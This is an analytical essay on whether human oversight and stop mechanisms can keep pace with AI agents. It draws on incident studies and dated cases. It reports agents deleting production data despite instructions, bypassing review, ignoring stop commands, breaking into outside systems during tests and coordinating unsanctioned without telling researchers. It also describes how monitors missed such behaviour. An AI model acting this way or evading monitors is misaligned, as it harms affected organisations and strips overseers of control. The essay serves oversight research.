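| Taking effect | The stop reaches the agent and halts it | 15 seconds | 3 |

The whole response takes 3 minutes and 45 seconds, during which the agent takes 45 more actions. If the alert arrives at midnight and nobody looks until 8 a.m., the agent takes 5,760 actions in the meantime.

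A better alert shortens the first stage but does little for the second, which tends to get longer the more an agent has done unattended. An organisation can remove most of the third by deciding beforehand who may stop an agent without asking permission. If a pause would do little harm, people can also change the order, pausing the agent first and finding out afterwards what it was doing. Knight Capital's staff instead looked for the fault while the orders continued. People easily overlook the last stage, which can fail if the agent itself has to read and follow the stop command.

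### Comparing the time to harm with the time to stop

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) studies security tests in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into real organisations' systems. To test this kind of oversight, it proposes comparing the shortest observed time an agent took to cause harm with the time needed to raise an alert and stop the agent under a realistic workload, including several runs at once. If the harm comes first, watching can't prevent it, so the system has to pause the agent before the harmful action.

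The test uses the shortest time because an average can hide the worst cases. Suppose harmful runs usually take 20 minutes to do damage, but one in a hundred takes nine seconds. A response of under four minutes is well within the average of almost 20 minutes, but it comes too late in every nine-second run.

The nine-second figure comes from a real incident. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with all its volume-level backups, in roughly nine seconds. The response in the table would have taken 25 times as long. Nobody could have intervened in time, but the agent could delete the data only because its access token allowed far too much. The token was meant for managing domain names but also allowed the agent to delete production data.

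The delay grows when one person oversees several runs at once. If each alert takes three minutes to handle and four arrive together, the last one waits nine minutes before anybody looks at it. Alerts from agents probably arrive together quite often, since agents that share a model and a faulty set-up are likely to go wrong in similar ways.

The test relies on the shortest time observed, which may not be the shortest possible, and a newer model may be faster. An operator therefore needs to allow a margin and repeat the measurement. Raftari's wider framework for securing agents is also still a proposal, not yet tested in experiments.

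An organisation can pass the test and still fail to stop its agents. In OpenAI's case, Raftari describes a response window of several weeks. By 26 May 2026, an internal team had seen that agents in cybersecurity tests were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, monitoring detected an agent scanning the network, but testing continued. Staff later dealt with an outage the agents had caused, removed the compromised system, and allowed testing to resume. Between 10 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

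That was 45 days after the first of these warnings and 13 days after the second. Faster alerts would have made little difference, because OpenAI's staff had noticed the signs but hadn't understood how they fitted together, and nobody had decided to stop the tests for good. Raftari attributes this partly to divided ownership, with each team having only some of the information.

Google's case shows why the pause has to come before the harmful action. Google said its Gemini model stopped by itself in all three of its intrusions, which is quicker than any person could have stopped it. But Gemini had already entered the systems by then.

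### What 695 incidents can show

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have made the largest study so far of how people lose control of agents. They started with 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents, as of 17 June 2026. They searched these for the names of 98 agent products, an "agentic" tag, or a title containing "agent" or "bot", and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They then excluded 135 that didn't involve a real agent, 52 in which the agent had caused no actual failure or harm, and 68 in which the failure didn't arise between the agent and people, leaving 695.

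To see what its search had missed, the study checked 280 of the remaining records and found 23 more relevant incidents. At that rate, it left out about 230 relevant incidents in the two databases and covers roughly three-quarters of the total.

The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and an incident could belong to several. They also coded the system's autonomy in each incident as low if the user took part in every contribution the system made, as in a chatbot conversation, and high if the system worked by itself between the times the user was involved. Two researchers coded a fifth of the incidents independently and agreed well, then divided up the rest.

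In 60 incidents, the problem was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop the action before it took effect, mainly because there was too little time. In 54 of these, the system had high autonomy. In another category of 42 incidents, somebody recognised the problem and tried to stop the system, override it or hand the matter to a person, but failed to regain control, mainly because the controls didn't work.

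Only 17 of the 42 involved high autonomy. Many of the other 25 involved chatbots, such as the companion app Replika, which kept making sexual advances after users rejected them. This is a serious failure, but it is weak evidence about whether a person can stop an agent that is changing files.

In 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and about 1% of the low-autonomy ones, people had too little time to intervene. Incident databases can't show whether autonomy makes this failure about 17 times as likely, because nobody knows how many times people used these systems without incident. They also leave out most successful interventions. Someone who stops an agent before it does any harm has little to report, and the study would have excluded the case anyway. The 17 failed interventions therefore came from an unknown number of attempts.

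Reporting is also uneven, because journalists write about dramatic failures of well-known products and companies seldom publicise mistakes they catch internally. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so comparing them with the others partly means comparing newer systems with older ones.

The collection can show how control fails. Users who regained control generally did so through a different route from the one they had used to give instructions, such as a second device or an administrator. In one case, an Alexa speaker in a flat in Germany started playing loud music at two in the morning. Its owner failed to stop it from his phone, and police entered the flat to unplug it.

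### Replit, Kiro and OpenClaw

In July 2025, a company founder was using a coding agent from Replit, a platform for building software. Wang and colleagues report that he had frozen all changes and repeatedly told the agent not to make any. The agent ran destructive commands on the live system anyway and deleted the production database. The founder learned of the deletion after it was complete, and the agent later reported that it had acted "without permission".

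The agent could still delete the database during the freeze because the freeze was only an instruction in a conversation and didn't change the agent's access. Read-only access would have prevented the deletion regardless of how the agent treated the instruction. The published account doesn't say how long the deletion took, but a slower agent would have helped only if the founder had been watching at the time.

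Permissions were also decisive in an outage at Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, in December 2025. The sequence was as follows:

1. Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, received the task of fixing a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access.
2. With that access, it bypassed the rule that two people must sign off changes to live systems.
3. It chose to delete the environment it was working on and build it again.
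4. An AWS service in mainland China went offline for roughly 13 hours.

The outage lasted 13 hours, but that doesn't show how long anyone had to intervene before it began. Once the environment was gone, a stop button would have been useless, and stopping the agent halfway through rebuilding might even have made the outage longer. Amazon had a safeguard that would have required a second person to review the change, but it failed because the agent had the permissions of someone who could bypass it. This was at least the second such disruption within months, and Amazon tightened its review requirements only afterwards.

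The third case went wrong at a different stage. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had been trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent for managing her email. It had worked well on a test inbox for weeks and she had come to trust it, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. In February 2026 she let it work on her real inbox and told it to confirm before acting. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records her explanation that the agent lost this instruction during context compaction, when the software condenses earlier parts of a long conversation to save space.

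The agent then began deleting emails. Yue saw this and repeatedly told it to stop, but her commands had no effect. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). She ran to the computer the agent was running on and ended the program directly. According to Wang and colleagues, it had by then irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

Yue quickly noticed and understood what the agent was doing and decided to stop it, so poor visibility wasn't the problem. Her stop commands went through the same conversation as her other instructions, and the agent stopped only when she ended the program from outside that conversation. The agent's speed affected how many emails she lost while she ran to stop it. But it could delete them only because the confirmation rule existed nowhere outside the conversation. If the email program itself had required confirmation, the agent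 couldn't have deleted anything without it, even after losing the instruction.

In a fourth incident from the same collection, a user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy up a computer desktop but couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. A working stop button wouldn't have helped, because the user didn't know to press it in time.

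### Intrusions that nobody noticed for months

Speed mattered much less in the intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In a later assessment, Anthropic says the runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so someone checking every few hours would have had several chances to stop each one.

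Anthropic took about three months to notice the earliest of these incidents, which happened in April, but less than a day to stop its tests once it began reviewing its records. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its own models had broken into Hugging Face prompted the review. Anthropic started it on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, identified all three incidents the next day, and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't detected anything themselves.

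Anthropic says that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner, but people couldn't have done this alone. The review covered 141,006 runs, six of which involved these intrusions. At ten minutes per run, one person working full time would have needed about 12 years to read all the runs.

Anthropic's first AI search of the records missed an incident because the set it examined left out some runs with internet access. Staff found those runs in August, and they included an intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that had happened about seven months earlier, in January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which a Claude model reviewed, and the search found no further cases of similar or worse severity. Software can evidently check far more records than staff could read, but it will miss incidents in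 records it isn't given.

The quickest response came from an automatic system at another organisation. In one of the tests, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had run it, including one that belonged to a security company. Claude used that company's login details to get further into its systems.

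Anthropic has since tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three main incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour, and the automated check in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three incidents. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the PyPI case because the reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. This supports the choice to hide the agent's explanations from the check in Claude Code. The results somewhat overstate how well the monitors work, because Anthropic already knew what it was looking for.

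### The Medicare portal

The Australian government took nearly three months to learn that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its websites. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what followed, using documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

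| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
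| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials know by about this date | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of test and training runs, so the first 54 days probably passed because the company hadn't seen it, much as happened at Anthropic. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI already knew. It then emailed Services Australia at an address for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, and the email sat there for almost 36 hours. Services Australia had a security centre that operated around the clock, but OpenAI didn't send the warning there first.

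By the time anyone outside OpenAI knew, there was nothing left to interrupt. The delay also mattered because the vulnerability was still there in September, and someone with worse intentions could have found it at any time during the summer.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, Compton reports in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (2026). The prime minister still expressed "extreme concern". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it had handled its response.

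Organisations in the position of Services Australia, or of the companies that Claude attacked, cannot shut the agent down. They can block its access to their own systems if they notice it, but otherwise they depend on the operator to notice, stop the agent and tell them.

### When stop buttons and rollback are enough

Under the EU's AI Act, people should be able to control a high-risk system by, among other means, a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that this works well for agents. They argue that a kill switch, which shuts a system down when certain events occur, requires someone to specify those events in advance, which will often be impossible for an agent in a new situation. A rollback, which returns a system to an earlier condition, requires a safe state to return to, and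 an irreversible action may leave none.

The objection to kill switches seems too strong, because a person can press a button without having foreseen the reason, and an automatic trigger can be broad enough to cover behavior nobody predicted. For example, a rule that halted a test on any connection to the outside internet would have stopped all of Anthropic's intrusions, though nobody had foreseen that a model would publish malicious software. The trigger has to work outside the agent's control, and somebody has to accept the false alarms. Raftari suggests setting two thresholds before a run starts. At the lower one, the system pauses for a person to review it, and at the higher one, it stops everything related.

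Irreversible actions are a more serious problem for both tools. Wang and colleagues describe a financial company whose agent exported 45,000 customer records after receiving a deceptive request. The system logged the export only after the data had left. Stopping the agent then might have prevented a second export, but no rollback could have undone the first disclosure. In another incident, Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's entire drive partition while clearing temporary files for one project. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

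Actions outside the operator's own systems are also hard to undo, even when they look minor. One agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list. When the user asked it to reverse this, it reported that it couldn't restore the person's place. In an older case, an Australian telecommunications company's software kept sending technicians out on unnecessary jobs while staff tried to stop it. Stopping the software wouldn't have recalled the technicians who had already left.

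Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause harm. If an agent has taken money out of one account and not yet paid it into another, stopping it immediately leaves the money in neither account. Databases prevent this by treating such steps as a single unit that either finishes or has no effect. An agent that works across several companies' websites usually has no such safeguard.

A stop button is most useful when harm builds up in many small steps. Suppose an agent is deleting an inbox of 10,000 emails at five per second. Someone who stops it after 40 seconds loses 200 emails and saves the other 9,800. If the agent instead erases the whole inbox with one command, stopping it after 40 seconds saves nothing.

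Rollback is enough when the system keeps what is needed to undo the action, the agent can't delete it, and nobody outside the system has acted on the result. A programmer can usually undo an agent's edits to a file because the project's earlier versions are stored separately. PocketOS had backups, but the agent's token let it delete them along with the database. Wang and colleagues point out that whether an action can be undone depends on the agent's permissions, and that a designer can't simply add an undo button later.

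Even then, a rollback restores only the data in the last backup. If a company backs up its database every midnight and an agent deletes it at 5 p.m., the company loses 17 hours of orders and messages, plus whatever the outage costs.

An imposed delay can make an irreversible action reversible for a while. If a system hides deleted data for 30 days before erasing it, the shortest time to permanent loss rises from nine seconds to 30 days. A person who needs four minutes, or even a weekend, to respond then passes Raftari's test. But the delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion within the 30 days, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to document what its agent had done to the Medicare portal.

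## What does the record predict for AI oversight, and where does the comparison break down?

Judging by the record, human oversight of AI agents will fail first where an agent can act with little effort, repeatedly and irreversibly, and few people will anticipate the failure. The comparison breaks down mainly because a company that runs an agent can limit its speed, computing power and permissions, whereas website operators couldn't control how fast their visitors acted.

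### Four predictions

Each of these predictions could prove false within a few years.

1. Oversight that relies on a person's reaction time will fail first where actions are cheap, repeatable and irreversible, like the command that deleted PocketOS's database and backups in nine seconds. A rare or costly action usually gets more attention, and a reversible one leaves time for correction. So deleting data, sending messages and publishing software should cause trouble before signing contracts does. The prediction is wrong if people fail to stop agents just as often, per thousand actions, in slow or reversible work. Incident collections can't settle this, because they don't count the actions that went well.

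2. Oversight will look sound until volume rises. A team that can review 250 items a day has almost no backlog at 200, so nobody learns how near the limit is. When volume does rise, reviewers can hide the strain by skimming or skipping. At the company whose pull requests tripled, a third of them ended up with no human reviewer, yet the share that developers later undid stayed flat. Oversight that looks sound may also have been weak all along. Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, and only planted commands revealed it. If the same number of reviewers catch as many planted errors at ten times the volume, the prediction is false.

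3. Organisations will keep the human step in name while software makes the decisions. Most of the extra human reviews at that same company were approvals without a comment. Rules can encourage this, because somebody who clicks "approve" every five seconds may satisfy an auditor who only asks whether a person signed off. The signs to look for are more decisions per reviewer and fewer refusals. The prediction is false if organisations mostly hire enough reviewers or openly hand the decision to software. Anthropic did the latter with Claude Code. A developer's blog post, av.codes' *On agent swarms*, recommends it too, because a hundred agents need a hundred judgement calls at the same time and one person can make only a handful an hour.

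4. Trust will move to other components, which will then become the weak points. After websites gave up on puzzles, reCAPTCHA v3 came to depend on established Google accounts, and agents that used such an account passed. For agents, trust is likely to move to access tokens, identity systems and the AI models that do the monitoring. The prediction is wrong if most serious incidents still happen because a person approved something they should have refused.

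### Longer tasks and faster actions

How soon these predictions are tested depends partly on how much work people hand over to AI agents. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a related quantity called a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes skilled people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. To estimate this, METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the time a person needs.

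Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. A 27-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent works alone for 27 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent five times as fast would finish a 27-hour task in under five and a half hours, but a much slower agent with the same success rate would have the same time horizon.

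METR's time horizons also don't measure how many tasks an agent does. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so longer time horizons don't show that agents act faster or more often. Whether a person can keep up with agents depends on that speed and frequency. The Slammer worm, for example, couldn't plan but spread too fast for defenders to respond.

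Time horizons matter for oversight because they suggest how large a piece of work an agent can do before somebody has to step in. Suppose a developer used to give an agent ten half-hour tasks and look at each result, and now gives it one five-hour task. Nine of the ten natural checkpoints are gone, and the remaining one covers ten times as much work. In a January post by one of the measure's main authors, METR (2026) warns that an AI which needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways. If a person intervened half as often but each intervention took three times as long, their total work would rise by half.

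The time horizon trend seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the timings could shift them by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) adds that multiplying the time horizon by the same amount isn't always equally difficult. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

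How well the trend describes ordinary work is less certain. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons Naam derived from models' benchmark results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may arise because Naam estimated those time horizons from a general index of ability. But METR also found that models were weaker at work that needs judgement. When it had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

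Models do best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and human reviewers add least on those same tasks. If this success persuades people to give models work that calls for judgement, they will need careful reviewers after getting used to working without them.

### Where the comparison is weak

The operator's control over an agent is the best reason to expect oversight to work better than website safeguards did. A company could limit an agent to 100 actions an hour, which would give one reviewer 36 seconds for each. It could also withhold access to anything the agent doesn't need. A website owner can set rules for visitors but has to guess who they are, and they can come back under another name.

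Most of the failures in the record were therefore avoidable, but operators have often had this kind of control and not used it. Knight Capital had a $2 million limit that wasn't connected to anything, and PocketOS's agent had a token that allowed far too much. Commercial pressure discourages operators from using speed limits, because a limit slows their work every hour, the accident it prevents may never happen, and a competitor without one gets more done.

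Operators also can't control what they don't know about. *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) describes the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI meant them to work individually, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. Outsiders have even less control. PyPI and Services Australia had no say over the permissions or pace of the agents that reached them, so the comparison with a website holds fully for both.

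Another objection is that most agents aren't adversaries, so they find gaps in a safeguard only by chance, not by searching for them as an attacker would. A filter that stops 99% of agents' mistakes may keep doing so for years, whereas attackers would soon concentrate on the 1% it misses.

But volume causes trouble regardless of intent. The crawlers that strained Wikimedia's servers were only collecting pages. An agent with no hostile aim will also make some dangerous mistakes if it takes enough actions.

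An agent that isn't hostile may also fail to ask before it does something doubtful. *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026) quotes a conversation about the OpenAI agents between the journalist Ezra Klein and Helen Toner, who studies AI policy. Klein pointed out that the agents never asked the researchers in any of their messages whether they wanted this coordination, and Toner added that the agents didn't even mention it. Oversight that waits for the agent to consult someone would have failed here, so the system itself has to impose the pause.

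CAPTCHAs are a poor guide to what speed alone can do, because programs learned to read the letters and hired workers solved the puzzles at an ordinary human pace. The Slammer worm and Knight Capital's trading failure are much better evidence for the prediction about reaction time, since people would have had time to stop both if they had happened at human speed. CAPTCHAs mainly support the prediction that trust moves elsewhere.

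Programs that got better at reading letters defeated the CAPTCHA, but an agent that gets better at its job may be easier to oversee, because it makes mistakes less often. The number of dangerous actions still depends on how many actions the agent takes. If the share that are dangerous falls tenfold, that number halves when the agent takes five times as many actions as before and doubles when it takes twenty times as many. In either case the reviewer's job may get harder, because people who almost never see a dangerous request tend to stop expecting one.

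Many harms depend on somebody delivering goods, building a device or collecting cash, which slows them however fast the software is. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that every link between an initial failure and a permanent catastrophe needs its own evidence, including the failure of people to intervene or recover. The loss of a database in nine seconds is not evidence that a far larger disaster would happen as quickly.

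This limits the predictions to actions such as deletions, disclosures, trades and computer intrusions, which can do their damage before anything physical happens. Where harm requires a physical step, that step works like an imposed delay and helps only if somebody is watching during it. An agent may also be able to arrange the step easily by hiring people. The CAPTCHA-solving services had hundreds of people ready to do what software then couldn't, for a tenth of a cent each time.

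### AI monitors and shared blind spots

The most practical objection is that an AI monitor can check an agent's actions as fast as the agent takes them, so human reaction time no longer matters. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Code's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. Monitors can also read more than a person can. In tests before OpenAI released GPT-5, AI review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

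METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes tests in which a monitor model reviewed an agent model's actions and flagged any sign that the agent was pursuing a second task alongside its assigned one. The monitor's accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent.

The strongest available monitor for a company's newest agent may well be the same model, or a similar one trained on much the same data. That monitor is also the most likely to miss what the agent misses. A model from another developer may miss different things, but it may also be weaker.

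A monitor that shares an agent's blind spots can miss most of the agent's dangerous actions and still do well on ordinary tests. Suppose an agent meets 1,000 situations in which the obvious next step is dangerous. It recognises the danger in 950 of them and proposes the dangerous step in the other 50. A monitor that also recognises 95% of dangers, independently of the agent, would stop 47 or 48 of those 50 steps. If instead 40 of the 50 dangers the monitor misses are ones the agent also missed, it would stop only ten. Both monitors would score 95% on a test that used all 1,000 situations.

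It isn't clear how closely real monitors resemble the second one. In a study of more than 350 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, but the study didn't test them as monitors. An early version of Claude Code's check missed 17% of real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and 12% of artificial attacks. Shared blind spots would make the miss rate higher for real cases, but with only 52 of them, the difference could easily be due to chance.

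In at least one clear case, a monitor repeated an agent's mistake. The monitor that missed Claude's attack on PyPI had read reasoning in which Claude called the environment a simulation. Hiding the reasoning from the monitor prevents that mistake, but it would also have hidden some of the evidence of GPT-5's cheating. Operators who can afford it could run one monitor with access to the reasoning and another without it.

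Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models. If a thousand companies use the same monitoring model, a trick that gets past it works at all of them at once. Human reviewers rarely all miss the same thing at the same time, although they miss more than the model does.

AI monitors solve the problem of speed but only part of the problem of error. The most useful test would use real mistakes by agents that the monitors' developers haven't seen. If monitors did as well on those as on planted dangers, the fear that they will become the new weak point would look exaggerated.

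### Proposals that create time and proposals that assume it

In Schwartau's terms, a proposal creates time if it slows harm or speeds up detection and reaction. It assumes time if it requires people to step in without changing any of these speeds.

**Banning large swarms.** Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, wants to outlaw large swarms of them. He argues that people can follow only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten", and that the potential for mischief grows with the number. He also cites a paper on such swarms by Google DeepMind researchers, who argue that shared systems are governable only if they are easy to monitor. The researchers hope that agents will monitor one another, but admit that how to do this is an unsolved problem. Davenport concludes that people must do the monitoring, so the groups must be small.

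A ban would give reviewers some time, since fewer agents usually take fewer actions, but the number of agents is a poor measure of a reviewer's workload. A single agent deleted PocketOS's data. Ten agents that each act every five seconds would need 60 reviewers, while a hundred that each make one decision a day might need only one. A cap on the number of actions per reviewer would fit the problem better.

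A ban would also be hard to enforce. A company could split 10,000 agents into a thousand groups of ten, much as the ticket broker allegedly spread its purchases over many accounts. The law would have to define when separate groups count as one, including when agents begin to work together without anyone telling them to, as OpenAI's did.

A ban would also mean giving up benefits. Davenport notes that a swarm of about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, though OpenAI couldn't rule out that the agents had accessed data from a researcher who was close to solving it. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) says he had expected that people would need to design how groups of agents work together, but now thinks AI can learn this too. If so, large groups will probably become more useful, and people will understand less about how they are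 organised.

Others would regulate the agents' environment. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that safety will depend on the environment that agents share as well as on each model. An operator could, for instance, let agents communicate only through channels it has approved. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects agents with different owners to bargain with one another, mostly unseen by people. Limiting the size of each owner's swarm would do little to address this. Baronchelli would give different institutions different powers over the bargaining, and asks whether someone harmed by the outcome could reach anyone with the authority to correct it.

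**Waiting before using a new model.** Anthropic's proposal creates time by imposing a delay. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced on 30 November that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The purpose is to stop AI from improving its successors faster than people can follow. Anthropic calls this an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the commitment in full, along with Amodei's suggestion that the law should require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

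Two analyses estimate how much such waits would slow AI development overall. Lifland wrote *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model, so the two analyses aren't independent. All the figures are very uncertain and assume that the wait applies again to each new AI model.

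| What AI reaches later | With 14-day waits | With longer waits |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks later | About 2 months later (60–90 days) |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks later | 3.5–5 months later (60–90 days) |
| Superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days later | 126 days later (60 days) |

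The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock contrast these delays with Amodei's own earlier statement that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. They estimate that even the 60-day wait gains only about four months.

Häggström's more basic objection is that the waits would add up to only 84 days, even if AI needed six more generations to escape human control and nothing happened during the waits. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop, whatever its competitors do. Lifland welcomes the waiting period, partly as practice, but wants longer waits, limits on the computing power used for AI research, and a pause while governments negotiate.

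In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can make the risks very small if they choose well. Lifland replies that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international deal.

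The wait also gives Anthropic's staff two weeks to examine a model before it helps build the next one. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that slowing down would let risk prevention keep up, provided that people used the time well. Anthropic took three months to notice that its models had broken into real systems, but once it began looking, it found the three main incidents within a day or so. Two weeks could therefore be long enough to run checks that are ready when training ends, but much too short to discover problems that nobody thought to look for.

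It also covers only one use of the model. Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during safety tests, and such tests would presumably continue throughout the 14 days.

The UK's proposal for keeping humans in control of AI mostly assumes that people will have time to notice problems and react. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies next year. Under the first, AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The proposal doesn't specify how quickly people must do this, or how to slow the AI down until they do.

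The government's own AI Security Institute doubts that the first half of this guardrail is possible yet. In a letter to Burnham the day before, it wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). It also found no reliable evidence that current techniques can keep more capable systems safe. For now, the guardrail is a research goal, and nobody could enforce it.

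Two of the other guardrails would help detect incidents sooner. Developers would report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how developers manage risks. A deadline would make the reporting guardrail much stronger. Britain's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If OpenAI had been under a similar duty when it documented the Medicare breach, Services Australia would have learned of it about four weeks sooner.

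The negotiations will take time too. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. If countries take a year to agree and METR's trend continues, AI will by then be able to complete tasks about ten times as long as it can now. Lifland's argument about China is still a good reason to negotiate, because one country's waiting period doesn't bind the others. An international agreement could create time if it required a waiting period in every country, but none of the four guardrails mentions one. The AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and those could include a waiting period.
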